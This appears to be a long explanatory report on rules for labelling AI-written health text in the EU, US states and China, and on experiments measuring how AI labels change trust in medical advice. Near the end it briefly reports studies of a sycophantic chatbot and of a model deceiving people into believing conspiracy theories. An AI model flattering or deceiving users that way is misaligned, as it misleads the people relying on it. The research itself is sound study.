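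If the man's doctor did read the draft, neither Article 50 nor AB 3030 gives the man a right to know that AI wrote it. Yet most of the US adults in Yam and colleagues' survey would want to know. The AI Act has a separate duty to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The 2026 amendment postponed that duty until at least December 2027, and a program that only drafts messages may not count as high-risk.

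Of the five texts, only the health article requires a label under EU law and nothing under California law. AB 3030 covers communications about a patient's own health status, which a general article does not discuss.

The man's sister does not have to label what she forwards, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The exemption would still apply if she posted the answer on social media. If she regularly earned money from a wellness channel, however, posting it there would count as professional use, and she would have to label any unreviewed AI health advice she posted publicly.

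The messaging app has no duty to add a label either. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and help people detect AI content. The chatbot's notice stays in the sister's chat window, and the message she sends contains at most the hidden watermark.

### Rules in other states and China

Texas requires disclosure even when a professional has reviewed the AI's work. Under SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use AI. A broader law, HB 149, has required health care providers since January 2026 to disclose any AI they use in a service or treatment by the day they first provide that service or treatment, with more time in an emergency. A patient might therefore get one notice at the start of care and never learn which later messages a machine drafted.

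Utah requires members of licensed occupations, including doctors, to disclose the use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health data and give personal medical advice. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025, barring AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients even if the clients know they are talking to a machine.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover far more text than the American laws. Services that write or converse like a person must add a visible label at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI content online must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers when they find one.

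The Chinese rules have no general exemption for text that an expert has reviewed, so a health article would need a label even if a doctor had checked every line. But a service may give a user an unlabelled copy on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. Someone who copied a single paragraph into a private message could also omit the visible label.

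### Should reviewed advice be exempt?

One argument for the exemptions is accountability, which was also CNPEN's main reason for wanting watermarks. A doctor who checks a draft and sends it is already responsible for it. In California, physicians must meet the same standard of care whatever tools they use.

The exemptions also give clinics and publishers a reason to pay for review, since it spares them the label. They make the label more informative too, because a disclaimer on every message that AI helped to write would not show patients which ones no clinician had checked. Under AB 3030, the disclaimer appears only on unchecked messages, so it gives patients who know the rule a reason to be careful. But few patients are likely to know the rule, because the disclaimer has to mention the AI but doesn't have to mention the missing review.

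These arguments all depend on how carefully people review the text. AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". The European Commission's detailed standard for published articles rules out cursory approval, but the Commission is less specific about what counts as proper review of a private message.

For illustration, suppose a doctor has 60 drafts to approve in a day. Comparing each one with the patient's chart for two minutes would take two hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds would take ten minutes. If 2% of the drafts contained a serious error and careful review caught 80% of them, 0.4% of the messages would reach patients with an error. If a glance caught only 20%, 1.6% would. The clinic might treat both as review and leave out the disclaimer, so a glance can qualify for the same exemption as a careful check.

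In a statement reproduced by the Medical Board of California, the California legislator Mia Bonta argues for another bill, AB 1979, by citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI model. Bonta concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The study shows that a clinician's involvement is no guarantee against bad AI advice, but it tested diagnosis with a biased model, so it does not show how often doctors miss errors in ordinary message drafts.

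The April 2026 version of AB 1979 would require a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a clinical decision based on AI output. Under the bill, clinical decisions include educating patients about their health problems, so it could cover the message about the man's liver. Each violation could cost up to $2,500. An earlier version would have barred AI from replacing professional judgement, but it met strong opposition and Bonta softened it. The California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente and Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, were still listed as opponents in May.

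Even a stricter definition of review would be hard to enforce. AB 3030 has no specific penalties and relies on each regulator's usual disciplinary process, as Mondaq's *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* points out. Publicly reported penalties are hard to find under Article 50, which has applied for only four months, and even under AB 3030, which is nearly two years old.

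Complaints are unlikely to reveal violations, because a patient who gets a portal message without a disclaimer cannot tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor reviewed it or the clinic broke the law. Regulators would have to inspect the clinic's records. Portal software could log how long each draft was open and what the clinician changed. If the log showed that a doctor had approved forty drafts in three minutes, the clinic would struggle to argue that anyone had reviewed them.

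## How an AI label changes trust in medical advice

Suppose a clinic follows California's law and puts a notice above a message about a patient's liver, stating that AI generated it. The advice stays the same, but the patient may trust it less. Researchers study this effect by giving everyone the same text and randomly varying its stated source. If people rate the text lower when they think a machine wrote it, the label must be responsible, because only the stated source differs between the groups.

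### Identical advice, different authors

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short question-and-answer exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a physician edited and checked them. The researchers told one group that a physician had written the answers, another that a chatbot had, and a third that a physician had revised a chatbot's answers.

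In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from AI, but no harder to understand. The effect on reliability was small, with the two groups' average ratings differing by 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had seen the physician's label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

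The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label (*d* of at least 0.31). Reis and colleagues had excluded 137 people who could not name the stated source afterwards, so the result applies to people who notice the label. Patients who skim past it would presumably react less.

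In July 2025, for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One scenario was about eating eggs with high cholesterol and another about chest discomfort. Across these two scenarios, the average credibility of the advice on a five-point scale was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Participants did not find the AI nurse's advice more credible than ChatGPT's, even though the AI nurse was described as medically trained.

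Credibility depended about as much on whether the advice matched people's expectations (3.46 when it did, 3.12 when it did not). For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care, and the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The unexpected advice scored 0.48 points lower than the expected advice, compared with 0.20 points lower in the egg scenario. The woman with the tight chest might therefore doubt correct reassurance even if it came from a nurse.

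People can also favour advice they believe a human wrote when nobody has told them its source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice about as well as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to the answers they believed experts had written. This is weaker evidence than a study with randomised labels would provide, since the clinicians may have attributed answers to experts because they liked them.

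### The penalty compared with no label

The experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Landrum and colleagues had no unlabelled group, so they cannot show whether the AI label lowered trust or the words "physician" and "nurse" raised it. Three other experiments made the comparison that is relevant to a clinic, between a message with an AI notice and the same message without one.

In an experiment in Germany, 1,029 people read the same argument for flu vaccination, attributed to STIKO (the country's vaccination committee), to ChatGPT, to both, or to nobody. Medical experts had actually written it. People rated the argument weakest and least correct when they thought ChatGPT had written it. The published figures for correctness contain a mistake. The three gaps between STIKO, no label and ChatGPT are all listed as 0.40, but two of them should add up to the third.

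Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts were about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Some had a badge saying that AI had generated or edited them, some had a statement that no AI was involved, and some had no label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested replies to patients.

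The table shows how much lower people rated text with an AI label. For the CDC posts, the "human label" is the statement that no AI was involved.

| Experiment | What people rated | Drop compared with a human label | Drop compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| German vaccination argument | Strength, 5-point scale | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Long and colleagues | Credibility, 7-point scale | 0.23 | 0.16 |
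| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction, 5-point scale | 0.13 | 0.09 |

In each case, the AI label lowers trust less relative to unlabelled text than to text labelled as human. The differences between a human label and no label were not statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, experiments that compare AI with a named professional overstate how much trust a clinic would lose by adding an AI notice.

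### Replies drafted for patients

In late 2023, Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each person read up to three imagined exchanges, about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply, and the survey named the clinician, a computer or nobody as its author. The researchers varied the real and stated authors independently, so some replies carried a false label.

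Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. The label mattered less than the text, with 82% of readers satisfied when the label said human, 81% when there was no label and 78% when it said AI.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the reply, so the effects of authorship and labelling can roughly be added together. An AI draft labelled as AI-written would score about 0.21 points higher than a clinician's unlabelled reply (0.30 minus 0.09). Satisfaction might therefore rise at a clinic that adopted AI drafts, even if it disclosed them. But satisfied patients have not necessarily received correct advice, and the respondents were older and more educated than those who did not reply.

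*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found the same split in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted health information written by AI more than information written by professionals, however it was labelled, but they also trusted information labelled as human more than information labelled as AI. However, before the German researchers tested labels, they had 294 people rate vaccination arguments with no stated source, and these participants rated the experts' arguments higher than those from an early version of ChatGPT.

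Real portal messages often combine AI and clinician writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. A clinic might hope that patients would accept such a message more readily if the notice mentioned the clinician's role.

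The experiments give little support for the hope that mentioning human involvement restores trust. Reis and colleagues found no difference in rated reliability or empathy between advice labelled as coming from AI alone and advice labelled as revised by a physician. In Germany, adding the name of STIKO, the country's vaccination committee, to ChatGPT's did not significantly improve ratings. Long and colleagues found that the label "edited by AI" reduced credibility as much as "generated by AI".

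Sixteen articles in the rapid review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* indicate that people trust an AI system's decisions more when a professional has validated them. A short label may not convey that validation, because readers who see "AI" and "doctor" side by side cannot tell whether the doctor studied the advice or just approved it.

### Lower ratings and actual behaviour

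Most of these studies asked people what they thought of someone else's advice. When Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers, 19.3% saved it after seeing the physician label, 18.5% after the AI label and 22.9% after the combined label. The differences were not significant. However, saving the link showed curiosity about the service, which people can have without taking its advice.

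Long and colleagues also found no effect on how often people clicked for more information. They did find an effect on learning, but their paper overstates it as 17% less information retained. The figure comes from a drop of 0.19 in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which means 17% lower *odds*. Participants answered 79% of the quiz questions correctly on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%.

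A label can lower people's opinion of a source without making its arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference.

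*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Talking to a chatbot raised people's support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with an AI notice and the EU's label. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the label, so inattention cannot explain the result. The study ruled out a difference between the two conditions larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

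Neither experiment was about health, where readers may care more about who is responsible for the advice. But both give reason to doubt that a small drop in credibility leads to an equal drop in people following the advice. A better test would track whether real patients act on the advice, for example by booking a scan or taking tablets.

AI labels seem to have little effect on people who already know they are using AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that a basic AI disclosure did not measurably change what participants thought of a chatbot. Someone who opens a chatbot herself to ask about a tight chest would probably react the same way.

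### Who distrusts the label

The penalty depends partly on how much people trust the alternative source. In the German experiment, the gap between STIKO and ChatGPT was wider among people who trusted science or STIKO more. Trust in AI did not affect the gap, but about half the participants had never used a tool like ChatGPT, and few trusted AI much.

Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of medicine, such as those who believed they understood their health better than most doctors do, considered the AI nurse more competent. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.18), so scepticism explains only about 3% of the variation in competence ratings. Still, an AI label might make advice slightly more acceptable to some people who would ignore a clinician.

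Trust also depends on the task. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, a 2026 survey of men under monitoring for prostate cancer, found a median trust of 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. For reading scans and biopsies, however, the typical patient trusted AI as much as he trusted the specialist. People may accept AI more easily for measuring a tumour than for advising them what to do about it.

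Two experiments found no sign that higher stakes increase the penalty for AI advice. Landrum and colleagues' participants penalised AI about as much for advice on eggs as for advice on chest discomfort. Cavalier and colleagues' respondents reacted similarly to the label whether the message was about a refill or a possible cancer, though the researchers say their sample may have been too small to show a difference.

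One experiment found that an AI label made false health information more credible. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, had 433 people in China rate eight health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four accurate and four based on known rumours. A red notice that the post "was detected as being generated by AI" lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false posts by 0.71.

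People rated the accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than the false ones when there was no notice, but rated the two about equally when there was one. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which could make a false claim look like neutral fact, and that favourable attitudes to AI in China may strengthen this effect.

This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, and it comes from only four false posts and a mostly young, highly educated sample. Researchers should repeat the experiment with more posts and in other countries before anyone treats the result as a general effect of labels. If the result held up, it would be a serious objection to China's labelling rules, which require a notice on this kind of post.

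### Is the penalty fading?

Cavalier and colleagues expect the stated author to matter less as patients get used to AI-written replies. There is little sign of this in medicine so far. Landrum and colleagues still found a clear penalty for the AI label in data from July 2025. Participants with more AI experience rated every source higher, including the human nurse, and experience did not significantly narrow the gap between AI and human sources.

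There are some hints that an AI label does not always reduce trust much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure reduced trust less among people with positive views of AI, so the loss of trust could shrink if those views spread. In an experiment with 997 people, reported in *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025), an AI byline did not significantly lower the credibility of news stories, some of which were about health.

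Comparing studies from different years cannot show whether the effect of an AI label has changed, because the studies used different texts, scales and human sources. The simplest test would be to repeat an older experiment unchanged. The one by Reis and colleagues, which used four exchanges, would be a good choice because its UK sample provides a baseline from before the recent growth in AI use.

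### Extra credit for unlabelled text

When only some texts carry a label, readers may trust the unlabelled ones more. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy to participants.

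AI labels have a similar effect on images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that seeing labelled images in Instagram-style posts made Germans consider unlabelled images slightly more authentic. This effect was about one-fifth the size of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content gained credibility, in two experiments with 11,044 people who rated political news posts.

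One-fifth is small for a single image, but unlabelled items may greatly outnumber labelled ones. If one item in ten were labelled and each of the other nine gained a fifth of what the labelled item lost, their combined gain would be 1.8 times that loss. This is only an illustration, because the effect may well be weaker when labels are rare, and the participants in these studies were not reading medical advice.

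The larger problem with health text may be that readers already assume a human wrote it. Cavalier and colleagues' respondents were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with those that named a clinician. Long and colleagues found that people did not suspect AI in unlabelled CDC posts, and that denying AI use did not significantly improve credibility. Readers may therefore trust an unlabelled machine-written message almost as much as a doctor's, even if they have never seen a label.

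The effect of an AI label on trust could change as readers come to expect AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people who know they are reading a mixture of human and machine writing distrust the text they believe AI wrote. Jakesch and colleagues first found it with Airbnb host profiles. Patient portals contain such a mixture, unlike chatbots. But an AI label can lower trust in medical advice even without a mixture. Participants in Reis and colleagues' study rated AI-labeled advice lower, although each of them saw only one kind of label.

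AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages also produces partial labelling, so a draft that a doctor had only glanced at could gain undeserved credit.

### When a label discredits sound advice

The advice in most of these experiments was sound, so a loss of trust could only do harm. Suppose 80% of patients would follow a recommendation they believed came from a doctor. If an AI label lowered adherence by the same 0.31 standard deviations that Reis and colleagues found for willingness, only about 70% would follow the recommendation. Among 1,000 patients advised to have a colonoscopy, the label would lead roughly 100 more to decide against it.

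That is probably close to a worst case. It assumes that people act on their ratings, and it compares the AI label with a doctor's name, when the usual alternative is no label. It also leaves out any benefit from patients rejecting wrong advice. An experiment can measure that benefit only if it includes wrong advice, as Shekar and colleagues did in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

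### The price of admitting to AI help

When doctors disclose that they use AI, people can lose trust in the doctor as well as in a particular message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and the others did not mention AI.

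Participants rated doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even if the doctors used AI only for paperwork. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 when doctors used AI for administration, and to about 3.15 when they used it for diagnosis or treatment. The advertisements may exaggerate the effect, because readers can wonder why a doctor would choose to advertise AI.

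The same penalty appears outside medicine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read human-written news, travel, health and humour texts and thought less of creators who had supposedly used AI. *LLM or Human?* reports that these participants did not lose trust in the quality of the text.

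Doctors therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, but being found out can reduce trust more than disclosing it. After some participants had seen the posts, Long and colleagues told them that news reports had exposed the CDC's secret use of AI. Trust in the agency fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.01 when the posts carried an AI label from the start. In Long's experiment with news stories, late disclosure also caused significant damage, while an upfront byline did not.

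On those figures, an agency that hid its AI use would lose more trust on average than one that disclosed it early if the chance of exposure were above about 2% (0.01 divided by 0.51). The 0.01 is imprecise, though. If early disclosure actually reduced trust by 0.17, near the upper end of what the data allow, the threshold would be a third. Patients can rarely tell that AI drafted a message, so a doctor may reasonably judge the risk of exposure to be low.

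The calculation also measures only trust in the agency. Early disclosure made the posts themselves less credible, and a doctor who wants a patient to take a medicine may care more about whether the patient believes the message than about reputation. Where the law requires no notice, as with reviewed messages in California, both self-interest and concern for the patient can give the doctor reason not to disclose the use of AI.

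### The right to know

Cavalier and colleagues disagree, arguing that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of medical advice. Clinicians already know far more than their patients, and hiding AI's part in a message would widen that gap. On this view, a clinic owes patients the truth even if it lowers their satisfaction, which fell only slightly.

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby doubts that a notice saying only that AI was involved respects patients in any useful way. Patients learn little from such a notice, while a full account of the system's risks and benefits may overwhelm them. One could also object that doctors do not normally tell patients which textbook, template or colleague they consulted, so it is unclear why they should disclose their use of AI.

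Patients treat AI as different, as Yam and colleagues' survey showed. The drop in trust when advice is labeled as AI-generated also suggests that its origin matters to them. If a clinic stays silent because patients would object, it is withholding the information for the same reason they would want it. Their objection may rest on prejudice, but the clinic could disclose the origin, explain why the advice is sound, and let them decide.

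Patients have a right to know, but they can still be harmed if they reject good advice after reading the notice. That right also does not require notifying every patient, since some may prefer not to be told. Cavalier and colleagues consider letting each patient choose, and find this ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A portal could ask once, at registration, though people who have never thought about AI-drafted messages may not have a settled preference.

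For now, Duke has chosen a brief notice. Of the 893 people who ranked five possible wordings, 33% put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It names the doctor as the writer and does not mention AI. A patient who received it under an AI draft that the doctor had only approved could easily conclude that the doctor had written the message and used software only for minor help, such as checking the spelling.

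## Whether disclosure reduces over-reliance

A label that lowers trust helps readers when the advice is wrong and harms them when it is correct. To tell whether disclosure reduces harm, researchers have to measure how much it reduces people's use of both wrong and correct advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians rather than patients. The physicians answered questions with and without a language model's help. When they were wrong on their own and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

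When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted right advice more often (77% vs. 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% vs. 92%). A single rating of average trust can hide this difference, since it would have shown only that trust went up.

### What a label does to 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are harmful, and people follow 70% of each kind. A plain "made by AI" label then makes them warier of every answer, so they follow only 60% of each kind. The number of right answers they follow falls from 56 to 48, and the number of harmful ones falls from 14 to 12. The label is therefore beneficial overall only if following a harmful answer does, on average, more than four times as much harm as following a right one does good.

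A different notice might help readers tell right answers from harmful ones. If readers who saw it followed only 68% of the right answers and 40% of the harmful ones, it would prevent 6 harmful choices and only 1.6 good ones. The notice would be worthwhile even if a harmful choice did only a third as much harm as a good choice did good.

The same *p*, *B* and *C* as in the inequality for calibrated reliance (chance of right advice, benefit and loss) give a general rule. If a notice lowers the share of right answers that people follow by *d*ᵣ and the share of harmful ones by *d*ₕ, it pays when

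(1 − *p*) *d*ₕ *C* > *p* *d*ᵣ *B*

For the plain label, the two drops are equal and cancel, leaving (1 − *p*)*C* > *pB*, the reverse of the earlier inequality. A label that makes readers equally wary of right and wrong advice therefore helps only if the advice was already not worth following.

That conclusion assumes that every answer has the same stakes. A plain label could still help if it made people more cautious only when the stakes are high, as with advice on blood thinners rather than cough syrup. But Landrum and colleagues found about the same penalty for advice on eggs as for advice on chest discomfort, so there is little reason to expect a label to have this selective effect.

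The balance also shifts as models improve. The next table keeps the same drops in following and changes only the share of right answers:

| Right answers out of 100 | Harmful choices the plain label prevents | Good choices it loses | Cost ratio at which the plain label pays | Cost ratio at which the selective notice pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19 | 1.3 |
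| 99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99 | 6.6 |

As a model improves, a plain label prevents fewer harmful choices and discourages more good ones. If 99 in 100 answers are right, a harmful choice would have to do 99 times as much harm as a good one does good before the label was worthwhile. That is possible when an error could be fatal, but not for most questions people ask.

It is hard to say which row describes today's chatbots. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports an audit in which experts judged 19.6% of answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. Those rates are close to the first row, but the auditors chose topics that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and cancer, and tested the chatbots in February 2025. Current models probably do better on ordinary questions.

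Even for a known model, the measured error rate depends partly on the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found this in recent models, using 17 scenarios to test whether the models would underestimate how urgently a patient needed care.

### The experiment with inaccurate answers

Shekar and colleagues' *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* is one of the few labelling studies that included doubtful advice. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help.

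Four physicians marked each of GPT-3's answers yes, maybe or no for accuracy. An answer counted as high accuracy if none of them marked it no and at most two marked it maybe, and as low accuracy if most marked it maybe or no. By this standard, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

"Low accuracy" is broader than "wrong". The physicians were instructed to choose "maybe" for information that was debatable or depended heavily on the patient's situation. They did not rate how much harm an answer could do.

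The physicians who rated the AI-generated answers knew that a machine had written them, which may have made their ratings stricter. When three of these physicians later rated doctors' replies too, the doctors' replies averaged 8.12 for accuracy on a scale from 3 to 9, and GPT-3's averaged 7.00. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, gave the doctors' replies an average of 8.24 and GPT-3's 8.11, so some of the answers in the low-accuracy group might well have passed a blind review.

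About 100 people took part in each of three experiments. Each person read ten question-and-answer pairs, drawn from a pool with 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate answers by GPT-3 and 30 inaccurate answers by GPT-3. In the first experiment, participants guessed the source of each answer and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, participants were not told the source of the answers. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also imagined that they had asked their own doctor the question and rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would follow the advice. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers, which physicians had doubted, as the accurate ones, which physicians had approved. The average ratings were 3.85 for inaccurate AI answers, 4.00 for accurate ones and 3.68 for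 doctors' answers, and the differences were not significant.

The third experiment added labels. Participants read that all ten answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the real source. The table shows how willing they were to follow GPT-3's answers, with the second experiment in the first row:

| Stated source | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
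| None (second experiment) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0.15 |
| Doctor | 4.14 | 3.69 | 0.45 |
| AI | 3.93 | 3.69 | 0.24 |
| Doctor assisted by AI | 4.00 | 3.83 | 0.17 |

Compared with the doctor label, the AI label lowered willingness to follow accurate answers by 0.21 points and had no effect on willingness to follow inaccurate ones. A useful label would do the opposite, making people less willing to follow inaccurate answers without discouraging them from following accurate ones. Trustworthiness ratings followed a similar pattern. The AI label lowered them significantly for accurate answers, from 4.55 to 4.10, but the drop for inaccurate answers, from 4.09 to 3.93, was not significant.

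The AI label looks better when compared with the unlabelled answers in the first row. Willingness fell by 0.07 for accurate answers and by 0.16 for inaccurate ones, so the label seems to have deterred people slightly more from the inaccurate advice. However, the researchers did not test this comparison, which is between two separate groups of participants. Each figure for a labelled answer is based on only about 110 ratings, so chance could easily produce differences of this size in either direction.

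Shekar and colleagues give good evidence that people will accept doubtful medical advice, but almost none on whether labelling the advice as AI-generated would stop them. Their participants were also not ill and had not asked the questions themselves. A patient with a real symptom might read more carefully or be more eager to believe good news.

GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, and its answers averaged just over 40 words. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to spot. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the labelling experiment with a current model.

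The nearest recent parallel is *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), in which people judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. They rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and that of incorrect ones 3.63. This difference is so small (*d* = 0.16) that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time. Participants rated medical answers lower than the others overall, so they may have been more careful with medicine. But like the plain label in the example, general caution also makes people miss good advice.

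### People who know they are asking a machine

A large randomised study from Oxford suggests that even when people know their advice comes from a chatbot, they often ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

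Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). The table includes the control group's 47% for naming a condition, a figure from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
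|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

The models did far better alone than with people, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

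Users also did little better than chance at sorting good suggestions from bad ones. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, but only about a third of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, less than five percentage points better than picking suggestions at random.

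These participants both over-relied and under-relied on the model, keeping wrong suggestions and dropping right ones. All of them knew that they were using a language model, so the study shows that people can know the origin of advice and still judge it poorly. It cannot show how they would have done without knowing, because it did not vary what they were told.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Even without a human involved, the three models chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time. A current model might prompt the student to say how quickly his headache began. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

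A much larger Chinese trial may help answer that. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI-assisted searching with ordinary internet searching among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Its results do not appear to have been published.

More recent experiments suggest that a chatbot's conversational style contributes to over-reliance. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The participants knew they were talking to a machine, but its conversational style weakened their usual belief that machines lack human intuition, so this knowledge had less effect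 on their trust.

Outside medicine, chatbots can also mislead people who know they are talking to a machine. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories that participants had been unsure about. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them and had them talk to it again so that it could correct its false claims.

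### Why people stop noticing a notice

A repeated AI notice or a standing warning about mistakes appears under the 80 right answers as well as the 20 harmful ones, so it cannot help users tell which are harmful. A user who has seen the same line under fifty sensible answers can reasonably stop reading it.

There is little direct evidence of this habituation among users of health chatbots. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts on medicine, finance and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. For texts about AI, readers said a banner at the top influenced their opinions least (3.11 out of 5). Todkar takes this as a sign that people no longer notice such banners.

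The measure is poor, though, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so most of the score cannot reflect anything they read. Differences between placements were not significant overall, and each person saw only about ten texts in a single sitting. A proper test would follow the same users for weeks and check whether a notice that changed their behaviour on the first day still did so on the thirtieth.

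Notices can fail even when people have not grown used to them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education* titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings on a chatbot that tends to side with its user. Some of the stronger warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but none of the warnings tested made people less likely to be swayed by its advice.

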